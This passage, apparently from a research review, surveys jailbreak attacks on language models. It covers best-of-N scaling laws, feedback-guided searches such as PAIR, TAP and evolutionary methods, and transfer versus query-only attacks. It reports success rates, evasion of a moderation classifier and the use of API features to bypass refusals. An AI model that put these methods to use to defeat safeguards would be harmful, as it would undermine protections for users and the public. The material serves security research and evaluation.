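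Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this to make forecasts. They assumed that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), which gives a power law with exponent α. After estimating α from n tries per request, they extend the measured failure share to a larger N:

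U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α.

They tested this with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, using 100 tries per request to predict success after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points from putting each request's measured success rate directly into the formula for S(N). That direct method treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as having p = 0, and so predicts that it will never succeed.

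Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes succeeded less often at first than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

### Does the exponent stay the same?

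Two later accounts depart from a simple power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, measured how success grew with and without an optimised attack string added to each request. Without one, the failure share fell as a power of N. With one, it fell much faster on a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though a stronger GPT model kept to the power law. Their formula for both cases is

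U(N) ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

The value of μ depends on the requests that the model handles most safely. If attack success rates on these requests get arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If a strong attack has some minimum chance of success even on these requests, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the switch to exponential decay. Biroli tested five open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on up to 400 harmful requests. Two of the Qwen models received 10,000 variants of every request.

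Biroli's explanation borrows from the physics of particles crossing barriers. The chance that a reply to a particular variant is unsafe is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

with a maximum of 1. Here α (unrelated to Feng and colleagues' α) is the request's baseline safety, η is a barrier that varies randomly from one variant to the next, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Five numbers then describe a model's response to the attack: the average and spread of baseline safety across requests, the average and spread of their susceptibility to altered wording, and the correlation between baseline safety and susceptibility.

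Under these assumptions, the logarithms of the requests' success rates roughly follow a bell curve. Extremely resistant requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, and increasingly so as p approaches zero. The exponent therefore rises slowly as N grows, whereas under an exact power law it would stay constant. Biroli measured such a rise on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the stricter of two judges, the exponent was 0.13 at 30 variants, 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000.

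A model with five parameters can fit many curves, so its predictions are a better test than its fit. Biroli fitted it to 100 variants per request and predicted the failure share for up to 10,000 variants. On the two Qwen models, the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution was off by 1.6 on one model and 1.9 on the other. With the stricter judge, the five-parameter model was off by less than 1.1 and the Beta distribution by 1.5 and 1.7. Feng and colleagues' own forecasts of the success rate were too low in nine of their twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, as they would be if the exponent rose.

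Biroli attributes the exponential decay to testing on a limited number of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that one. Similarly, in the example with two groups, almost every request remaining after 1,000 tries has p = 0.001, and U(N) then drops exponentially, from 18% at 1,000 tries to 0.002% at 10,000. In Biroli's data, the exponential drop began later when the set of requests was larger, as expected under this explanation.

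That does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli didn't test optimised attack strings. Such a string raises success rates, so the hardest request should also succeed after fewer attempts, and both explanations therefore predict an earlier drop. Running the same attack on increasingly large sets of requests could distinguish the two explanations. If the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success, the drop should stay at about the same N as the sets grow.

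A judge's errors can look like such a minimum, because the judge will wrongly flag some replies from even a perfectly safe model. Biroli checked a sample of replies by hand and estimated that only 14% of those flagged by the more lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one. The exponent rose under both judges, so the lenient judge's errors can't fully explain the rise.

The larger limitation for query-only attacks is that most of Biroli's runs varied the requests by adding random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. An API user can send only text and cannot do this. One smaller run changed characters instead, on a single model with 100 requests and 100 variants of each. The five-parameter model fitted that run well too, though with different parameter values. But every run with 10,000 variants used embedding noise,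 so the evidence for a rising exponent at large N comes from an attack that cannot be carried out through an API.

### Extrapolating from a small test

A provider can't test every request thousands of times before each release, so it has to extrapolate, and the choice of curve affects how safe a model appears. Biroli's exponents for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that the failure share fell by a factor of about 4.6 between 100 and 3,000 variants. If the exponent had stayed at 0.24, its value at 100, the factor would have been 2.3. A provider that assumed a constant exponent and saw attacks fail on 60% of requests after 100 variants would expect them to fail on 27% after 3,000, when the true figure would be 13%.

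Other shortcuts can be less accurate. Treating requests that never succeeded as completely safe underestimates the risk even more, and applying the average success rate to every request overestimates it, as the Gemma figures showed.

Replacing the power law with Biroli's model still requires a lot of sampling. The fit used 300 replies to each of 100 variants, or 30,000 replies per request, to predict the result of 10,000 tries. Feng and colleagues used 100 replies to predict 1,000 tries, and their errors of a few points may be acceptable over that range. On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli found the two methods equally accurate up to about 300 variants.

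Beyond that range, any forecast from a small test depends on an assumption about the requests for which no attempt has succeeded. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, a saturating exponential in the attacker's computing resources, which rises and then levels off. If it levels off below 100%, the attack will never succeed on some requests. In a small test, these requests look the same as very resistant ones. Devoting more of the test to the requests that have not yet succeeded would reduce this uncertainty more directly than fitting a different curve to the same data.

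A forecast also applies only to the attack that produced its data. Hughes and colleagues combined random changes with a long series of sample exchanges in which a model complies with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the number of tries needed to succeed on 74% of requests from about 6,000 to 274. A provider that had tested only random character changes could not have predicted this drop from its curve.

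### What a fitness function has to beat

Attackers can use a fixed amount of computation to improve a prompt or to draw more replies from the prompts they already have. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared these two uses by testing five published attacks on four open models. The original attacks used most of their computation on optimisation and judged a single reply at the end. Drawing many replies instead raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation, or matched the original results with as little as a hundredth of it.

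Beyer and colleagues also found that many common optimisation methods had little effect on how harmful the replies were. An attack can therefore seem to improve through optimisation when most of its gain comes from extra samples. Most of the five attacks used the model's internals, and the study budgeted computation rather than queries, so the exact trade-off doesn't apply to attacks through an API.

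A fair test of a query-only attack compares it with random sampling that uses the same requests, judge and total number of queries, including the queries the attack uses to score its prompts. A fitness function can help more when the attacker wants a prompt that works reliably, because prompts that succeed once in random sampling often fail when resent.

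## Experiments with feedback-guided search

A feedback-guided attack may succeed because it sends many prompts or starts from a good one, so an experiment must account for both to show what the feedback adds. Researchers have tested several kinds of feedback, from token probabilities to the target model's choice between two prompts, but their main comparisons are usually between complete attacks.

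### Token probabilities

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used token probabilities to guide an attack they first released in 2024. They wrote a prompt by hand, appended a string of tokens, and changed a few of those tokens at random. They kept a change if it made the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search could take up to 10,000 steps per request.

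The experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful when a GPT-4 judge gave the reply the maximum score. The table shows the share of requests on which the best handwritten prompt succeeded, with and without the search.

| Target | Prompt alone | Prompt and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
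| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| R2D2-7B | 90% | 100% |

On Llama-2-7B, Andriushchenko and colleagues' search succeeded on only about half of the requests when it started from scratch. It reached 100% when they started it on hard requests with strings that had already worked on easier ones. A guided search can therefore use a success on one request to help with others.

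The handwritten prompt mattered as much as the search. The standard prompt never worked on GPT-4o, and searching from it helped little, but a prompt adapted to GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests before any search. On R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks that add strings to a request, searching from the standard prompt raised success only from 8% to 12%, while a differently structured prompt reached 90% without any search.

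However, the "prompt alone" results in the first column also depended on feedback from an earlier manual search. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the parts of their standard prompt by checking how each one changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probabilities, and they used probabilities again to adapt the prompt to GPT-4o.

The second column includes the effect of many more tries. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, random character changes alone had worked on most requests with GPT-4o, so some of the gain from 72% to 100% might have come from sending more variants, regardless of how the attackers chose them.

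The probabilities were also noisy. GPT-4 Turbo returned different values when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent it the same prompt 1,000 times, even though they had turned off the settings that normally make replies vary. The noise made the search less effective, but it still worked.

The researchers couldn't run the search on Claude because Anthropic's API did not return token probabilities. Instead, they tried a string found on GPT-4, with several random retries. It succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests with four Claude models but on none with Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. They then used an API feature that let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply. This needed no search, and the judge counted it as successful on every request with all six models, although the judge was wrong about roughly 20% of the replies from Claude 2.1.

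Withholding probabilities blocked one search, but the attackers found another weakness in the same interface. Two earlier attacks relied on a parameter that let customers shift the reported probabilities. They stopped working after OpenAI made a smaller change, so that the parameter no longer affected those probabilities.

### Replies read by an attacker model

An attacker can also have a language model read the replies and decide what to try next. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) called their version PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. An attacker model writes a prompt and receives the target's reply and a judge's verdict. It then writes a short assessment of what to improve and a new prompt. For each request, the researchers ran 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries.

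Out of 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna-13B (an open model), 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% with GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% or fewer with Llama-2-7B and two early Claude models. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. Ten popular handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on average 3% of the time on GPT-4 and 56% on Vicuna.

Up to 30 of the 90 queries in PAIR are opening prompts, which the attacker model writes before seeing any reply. When Chao and colleagues allowed up to 12 rounds, success was most likely on the first or second query of a conversation. Later rounds would succeed less often even if feedback helped, because the easiest requests succeed early and drop out. But Chao and colleagues also found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones, and that the attacker model got stuck repeating itself in conversations of more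 than 50 rounds.

They also removed parts of the attacker model's instructions. Success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87% without the written assessment of each attempt, and to 76% without examples of jailbreak prompts. Role-playing, one of three persuasive styles they suggested to the attacker model, accounted for 82 of the 88 successes in the main test on Vicuna. The guidance the attacker model received at the start therefore seems to have mattered more than its written assessments of the replies. But it still saw the replies after either change, so these tests don't measure the full value of feedback.

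*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for the harmful information, and the rest go to the target. If too many prompts remain, TAP keeps those whose replies scored highest.

On most targets, TAP succeeded on more of the 50 AdvBench requests than PAIR and used fewer queries. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 40 queries for PAIR. On GPT-4o, TAP reached 94% with 16 queries, while PAIR reached 78% with 40. Claude 3 Opus was more resistant. TAP succeeded on 60% of requests but needed 116 queries, compared with 24% and 55 queries for PAIR.

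Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts of TAP separately on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The off-topic filter evaluates only the prompt, before the target replies, so the queries it saves do not depend on feedback. Branching gives the attacker more varied prompts and also lets it select among them. The drop to 48% without branching could come from losing either the variety or the selection.

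The query counts suggest that much of TAP's success came from trying varied prompts. TAP can send at most 20 prompts in its first two rounds, and it doesn't discard any for a low score until the second round is over. Since attacks on GPT-4o took only 16 queries on average, many probably ended before TAP had discarded any prompts this way. The attacker model could still see the scores and replies, so feedback may have helped it write better variations.

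Mehrotra and colleagues also added Llama Guard, a classifier, to screen the targets' replies. On GPT-4o, TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests, no less often than without the classifier, but the average number of queries rose from 16 to 50.

### Refusal filters and judges' scores

Evolutionary attacks rely on selection more directly. Sun and Karafili's *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models* (CODASPY 2026) began with known jailbreak templates surrounded by unrelated text. Its program selected the fittest prompts, altered words at random and, in one version, swapped parts between prompts. Most of a prompt's fitness came from a guard model's estimate of how harmful the exchange was. The rest came from the prompt's similarity to the original request and a small bonus for replies that looked like instructions. The search ended when a reply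 contained no refusal phrase, or after eight generations.

The program worked far better on two of the three targets, all open models with one to seven billion parameters, than on the third. With the models' default system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the success rate rose from 20% to 100% on Vicuna-7B and from 13% to at least 99% on Llama-3.2-1B. On Llama-2-7B it rose from 1% to 24% or 30%, depending on the version of the program. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so these rates probably overstate how many replies were harmful.

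The lower figures are a weak baseline because they come from sending each request once, unaltered. The search's first generation already contained at least ten prompts built from templates that had worked elsewhere. On the easier models, the search often finished within a few generations, which Sun and Karafili attribute partly to these strong starting prompts.

The program also ran for 64 generations on one request that Llama-2 was especially likely to refuse. Fitness improved early and then stayed flat for long stretches, and similar prompts got similar scores. Price's equation implies that a graded score helps little when the judge gives almost the same grade to every failure.

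*LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) used evolutionary search to combine existing attacks. For each request, it first ran three attacks with only a few queries each: PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects and reuses strategies. A language model then blended the resulting prompts according to a set of weights. The search changed only these weights. A reply with a refusal phrase scored zero, and a judge graded all others from 0 to 10.

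Across six models, LASH succeeded on an average of 74.5% of 100 requests, compared with 40.7% for TAP and 27.5% for PAIR. Each attack could use up to 160 queries per request, and LASH used 30 on average, including those needed for its starting prompts. Three of the targets were open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the others were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 nano.

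The size of LASH's lead is uncertain because GPT-4o mini both guided its search and judged the final results, so the search could favour prompts that exploited this judge's mistakes. The results for the older attacks also depend heavily on how researchers run them. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that TAP succeeded on 4% of requests with Llama-2-7B and 98% with Vicuna-13B. Nafi and colleagues measured TAP's success rate as 31% on Llama-2-7B and 17% on the smaller Vicuna-7B, using different requests and a different judge.

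Two further tests show that blending helped. When Nafi and colleagues counted a success whenever any starting prompt worked, the success rate was 49% on Llama-2-7B and 65% on Vicuna-7B, compared with 80% and 83% for LASH. Giving every starting prompt the same weight reduced the success rate on GPT-4o mini from 85% to 24%.

But it is less clear that feedback helped find good weights. The search started with random weights and by default ran for only two generations. Longer searches did not consistently do better. The starting prompts could also take up to 20 of the 30 queries, so random blends may have produced many of the successes. Spending the same number of queries on new random weights, without using the scores to choose them, would show how much selection contributed.

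### Feedback on what a reply lacked

A single score doesn't tell the attacker why a reply fell short. In a study from October 2026, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, used a judge called Jev, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing a verdict. For each reply, Jev estimates whether the target refused, avoided the question or tried to comply, and how relevant, specific and complete the answer was. The score that guides the search is

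m = P × S,

where P is the probability that the target at least partly tried to comply, and S is how specific the answer was, from 0 to 1. An agreeable reply with no useful content therefore gets a low score.

The attacker model also receives the separate ratings. If an attempt improves on earlier ones and the target is trying to comply, the attacker model works on the answer's specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise it switches to another approach. When a conversation has run out of approaches, it restarts from the best attempt in any conversation.

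Tan and colleagues gave every attack only ten queries per request. On five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, their own attack succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests on average, compared with 73% for TAP, 60% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 59% for PAIR. Two judges that hadn't guided any of the attacks scored the results, so this comparison is fairer than the one for LASH.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the value of the diagnosis, because the attack also differs from the others in its judge, its list of approaches and its rules for switching. The attack runs six conversations in parallel. If it sends one query to each in turn, the first six queries are all opening prompts, and at most four of the ten can use an earlier reply.

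With a limit of five queries, the attack already led the best rival by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of the open models. If it cycled through its conversations, sending one query to each in turn, feedback could not have improved any of those five prompts. The lead would then have to come from better or more varied opening prompts, or from Jev's choice of which prompt to submit for the final assessment.

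Tan and colleagues also repeated their attacks on Qwen2.5-7B with Vicuna-13B as the attacker model instead of Mixtral, which they had used in the main tests. TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%, but that of their own attack fell only from 86% to 78%. Explicit advice may make up for a weaker attacker model. That advice includes both a suggested approach for every opening prompt and a diagnosis of each reply, so this test doesn't separate their effects either.

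### Asking the target to compare prompts

The attacks above get their scores from token probabilities or from a separate judge. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead showed the target itself two versions of a prompt and asked which was more likely to produce a certain result, such as an agreeable opening. If the target chose the new version, they kept it, made another random change and asked again.

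The researchers used comparisons because asking for a numerical rating had failed. In a test with altered pictures, they asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to rate its confidence that a picture contained a certain object. It nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, so small improvements didn't show. When it compared two pictures, its choices agreed much better with its internal scores. It chose the worse picture only when the two were close. More often it failed to detect an improvement, which slowed the search but didn't misdirect it.

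Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks on the 50 AdvBench requests, with a limit of 200 queries per request. They started from the prompts that Andriushchenko and colleagues had adapted to particular models. For comparison, they also reran that group's search on models that returned token probabilities.

| Target | Starting prompt | Search with comparisons | Search with token probabilities | Average queries with comparisons |
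|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 56% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 100% | not available | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | not available | 79.3 |

The results on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini provide little evidence about whether feedback helps, because the starting prompts already worked on many requests and the searches were very short. If each new variant had a 28% chance of success on every request, ten tries without feedback would succeed on 96% of requests. The true figure would be lower because requests differ in difficulty, but sampling without feedback could still account for much of the gain.

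The results on Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more persuasive because the starting prompt had failed on all 50 requests, but a few random changes to a carefully designed prompt might have been enough to succeed. A search that sent the same number of variants but accepted changes at random would show whether the feedback helped.

On GPT-4.1 mini, comparisons worked better than token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing the target directly toward an agreeable opening triggered its safeguards, while asking it about two prompts looked harmless. They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. In those tests, comparisons and token probabilities were about equally effective on GPT-4o, at 75% and 77%. Attackers can therefore still get graded feedback when token probabilities are withheld, if the target is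 willing to compare prompts.

GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, which left the attacker with no signal. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B always chose the first option, even after the researchers swapped the order.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. Their attacks took between 5 and 450 queries on average across pictures, prompt injections and jailbreaks. The picture experiments give the clearest evidence that model size matters. Among the Qwen models, the success rate rose from 5% with 3 billion parameters to 21% with 7 billion and 47% with 72 billion. Among the Llama models, it rose only from 26% with 11 billion parameters to 28% with 90 billion.

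Jailbreaking the larger Llama model took about half as many queries as jailbreaking the smaller one. But Claude Sonnet 4 resisted much better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in the picture tests GPT-5 mini resisted better than GPT-4o mini. A model's ability to make comparisons can help an attacker, but its safety training and willingness to answer also matter.

### Older and newer targets

Many of the highest success rates were achieved against small or older models. The original tests of PAIR, TAP and the token-probability attack used models from 2023 and 2024. Sun and Karafili attacked only small open models, and most of the targets in the studies by Nafi and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues were also open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

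Results on newer hosted models are lower and more varied. On GPT-5.4 nano, LASH succeeded on 31% of requests, TAP on 24% and PAIR on 1%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Tan and colleagues' ten-query attack succeeded on 19% of requests, TAP on 15% and PAIR on 2%. The same three attacks succeeded much more often on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 66%, 62% and 22%. All three models are lightweight, and Tan and colleagues caution that they did not test larger flagship models.

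PAIR does much worse than TAP on all three, but score-based selection may not be the reason. If Tan and colleagues ran TAP in its original form, the search would usually end after ten queries, before TAP had discarded any prompts for low scores. TAP's advantage would then come mainly from writing more variations and filtering out the irrelevant ones.

Additional queries helped most on the resistant model, Claude Haiku 5.5. When Tan and colleagues raised the limit from 10 queries to 40, success on that model rose from 19% to 31%, while success on the five open models rose only from 84% to 87%. Repeated sampling without feedback can produce even the larger gain, so these results don't show that feedback from the replies improved the search.

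## Query-only attacks compared with white-box and transfer attacks

Query-only attackers test their prompts on the target itself, so the provider can see their failed attempts. If they had the target's weights, or a similar model to practise on, they could make those attempts in private.

| | White-box attack | Transfer attack | Query-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The target's weights and hardware to run them | A surrogate similar to the target and hardware to run it | An account and a judge to score replies |
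| Cost on the target | None until the attacker uses the finished prompt | One or a few prompts per request | From a few queries per request to thousands |
| What the target's operator can see | Nothing if the attacker runs a private copy, otherwise the finished prompt | The finished prompts, including any that fail | The whole search, including every refused prompt |
| What makes the attack fail | The weights stay secret | The target differs too much from the surrogate | All candidates get the same reply, or access ends before one succeeds |

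These are the pure cases, and many published attacks combine them.

### One target, three kinds of access

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried to make models output 574 harmful strings word for word. This is harder than an ordinary jailbreak, where any compliant answer counts as success. Exact wording matters when other software acts on a model's output, because the text could be a command.

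Hayase and colleagues began with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds tokens to a prompt and improves them in small steps. At each step it uses gradients to shortlist changes, then runs the model to see which works best. Only the shortlist requires the model's weights, so Hayase and colleagues made it with a different, local model. They then chose from it according to the probability that the target model assigned to the harmful string.

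Their results on the open model Vicuna-7B cover all three kinds of access:

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Strings produced |
|---|---|
| GCG run on Vicuna-13B, result sent to the target (transfer) | 0% |
| Shortlist from Vicuna-13B, choice by the target (hybrid) | 38.8% |
| Shortlist and choice by Vicuna-7B itself (white-box) | 79.1% |

Pure transfer also failed on every string for three other pairs of open models. This may be because models with similar training tend to comply with the same prompts, but their exact wording depends on details that differ between models.

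On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the hybrid attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole run cost $80. The attack failed mostly on long strings. Hayase and colleagues repeated it on 39 of these with a longer prompt and a budget of $2 each, and it produced all 39.

Hayase and colleagues did not test pure transfer on GPT-3.5, and the transfer failures they report come from open models, so the study doesn't show that transfer fails on GPT-3.5, although it is often cited as a case where queries succeeded and transfer failed. Their local model, Mistral 7B, had no safety training, so it had no refusals to develop a jailbreak against. The attack also relied heavily on its starting prompts, which produced 28% of the strings before any search. When it started from random text instead, it succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings. It also required token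 probabilities, which became more expensive to obtain after OpenAI changed its API in March 2024.

Hayase and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's moderation classifier with no local model at all, using the scores that it returned for each text. After 2,000 requests, each scoring 32 texts, they had a single string that stopped the classifier from flagging 99.2% of 554 harmful texts they had not used in the search. (It had already missed about a third of the full set without help.)

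### What the weights add

Gradients may add little for an attacker who can read token probabilities. Hayase and colleagues halved the number of queries GCG needed by trying changes in a more efficient order. When they dropped the gradients and tried random changes in the same order, the attack still did about 30% better than the original GCG.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, gave GCG and a random search the same budget of 250,000 evaluations on Llama-2-7B. GCG succeeded on 45% of requests and the random search on 42%, a difference within the margin of error. Their full method reached 80%, mainly because it kept many candidates from the search and used a classifier to check which ones drew harmful replies. They conclude that this check matters more than access to gradients, but they did not give GCG the same check, so only the comparison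 of 45% with 42% isolates the effect of gradients. The random search needed far more detailed probabilities than most hosted models return.

GCG is a weak standard for white-box attacks, so a query-only attack that matches it still falls well short of what an attacker with the weights can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones and working within a fixed amount of computation. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that OpenAI built to screen messages, the agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100% and 82%.

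*Claudini* describes these algorithms as transferring between models, because the agents had used three smaller, unrelated models to develop the ones they used against Meta-SecAlign. The transferred algorithms still need the gradients of the model under attack to produce a working string, so the result gives no direct help to someone with only an API account.

Access to the weights helps most when the target refuses everything and a query-only search has no successes to build on. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (October 2026), Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues studied this case by training language models to write jailbreaks for another model, using a judge's scores as the reward. One group of attacker models trained directly on the target, which requires only queries. Another group trained first on a copy of the target altered to rarely refuse, then on copies closer and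 closer to the original. Making these copies requires the weights.

Burzyński and colleagues picked requests about chemical weapons, explosives and drugs on which thousands of earlier attempts had all failed. They tested four requests on each of three targets: gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, and Gemma 4 31B without reasoning. Direct training never succeeded in 11 of the 12 cases and succeeded on 16% of attempts in the other. Training through altered copies did better in all 12, with average success rates from under 1% to 61%, although some runs on Gemma never succeeded. Price's equation predicts this failure of direct training when every candidate scores zero.

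The result was different when one attacker trained on eight requests of varying difficulty. The table shows the success rate per attempt on 39 other requests. The third method also uses an altered copy of the target, but corrects the score for how likely the original is to give the same reply.

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
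| Through a series of altered copies | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| On one altered copy, with corrected scores | 60.0% | 62.8% |

On gpt-oss-120b, direct training worked about as well as training with the series of altered copies. The attacker probably had its first successes on the easier requests and applied what it learned to harder ones. On Gemma, two of the three direct runs still had almost no success. So an attacker without the weights can sometimes get past the initial refusals by practising on easier requests, but not on every model.

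### The case for transfer

If a jailbreak developed on an open model works on a hosted one on the first try, the provider has no failed attempts to notice, and the attacker risks no account while searching. The attacker can also use as much computation on the open model as their budget allows, and use the resulting jailbreak on several targets.

Transfer attacks have worked on leading models. Hayase and colleagues report that strings developed on Vicuna models by Zou and colleagues in 2023 succeeded on 46% of requests with GPT-4 and 66% with Google's Bard, but only 2% with Claude.

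*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) used a language model that can fill in missing text to write prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful reply. In the best recent result, prompts from an open model with eight billion parameters succeeded on 53% of harmful requests to GPT-5, according to Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*. The next best automated method, best-of-N, reached 13%.

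That comparison may not show that transfer beats sampling on the target. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), which later tested the same technique, took its best-of-N prompts from attacks on Llama-3-8B and then tried them on other models. If the GPT-5 test worked the same way, it compared two transfer attacks, and best-of-N did not get the thousands of tries on the target that make it effective. The 2026 paper also found that the generated prompts transferred better than GCG's, but all five of its targets were open models, and two were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B.

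CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) is a September podcast with Matt Fredrikson, who heads the AI security company Gray Swan. Its description mentions jailbreaks "found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems" but names no study. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG, which Fredrikson co-wrote, fits this description, so the remark may not refer to recent models.

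Gray Swan's own recent data on transfer are mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models through material that the models had to process. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Some strategies worked on several model families and on 21 of the 41 tasks. The organisers also released 95 attacks, chosen because they had worked on Qwen but on no closed model, so the number doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. General strategies may transfer more easily than finished prompts, but prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, and jailbreaks may behave differently.

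Whether an attack transfers depends heavily on how similar the models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Attacks that use altered images follow the same pattern. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), an attack developed on eight models very similar to the target succeeded almost every time, but it failed on a target that had been trained differently. An attacker usually has to send prompts to a closed model to find out how similar it is to an open one.

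A transfer attack loses much of its advantage in secrecy once it needs several tries. Nurlanov and colleagues developed prompts on groups of three small open models, then tried up to 20 prompts per request on older hosted models. They succeeded on 83% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22% with GPT-4 Turbo, so most of the prompts sent to GPT-4 Turbo must have failed. TAP, which searches on the target, succeeded on 84% of requests with the same model. That gap is large for a similar number of queries, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

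The 22% success rate also depends on feedback from the target. The group of surrogates that did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini succeeded on only 12% of requests with GPT-4 Turbo. A different group reached 22%, and an attacker would have had to try both on GPT-4 Turbo to know which was better. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, whose attack has the target compare prompts, also report gains of up to 33% over transfer attacks.

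### What "without a surrogate" means

Some query-only attacks train a surrogate, although such attacks are often said to need none. In *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) search for a string that makes the target comply when added to a harmful request. They send candidate strings to the target, score the replies with a separate classifier, and train a small neural network to predict the scores of untried strings. These predictions determine which candidates they send next. They report success rates above 80% on models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

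Jawad and colleagues call this network a surrogate model, but it only summarizes how the target has already replied. Unlike the surrogate in a transfer attack, it cannot answer a prompt, and the attacker still queries the target with every string they consider using. The network is meant to make each reply informative about many untried strings, which works only if similar strings tend to get similar replies.

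Jawad and colleagues' attack is query-only because they test every string on the target, whereas Papernot, Jha and colleagues altered the images for their transfer attack using only the surrogate.

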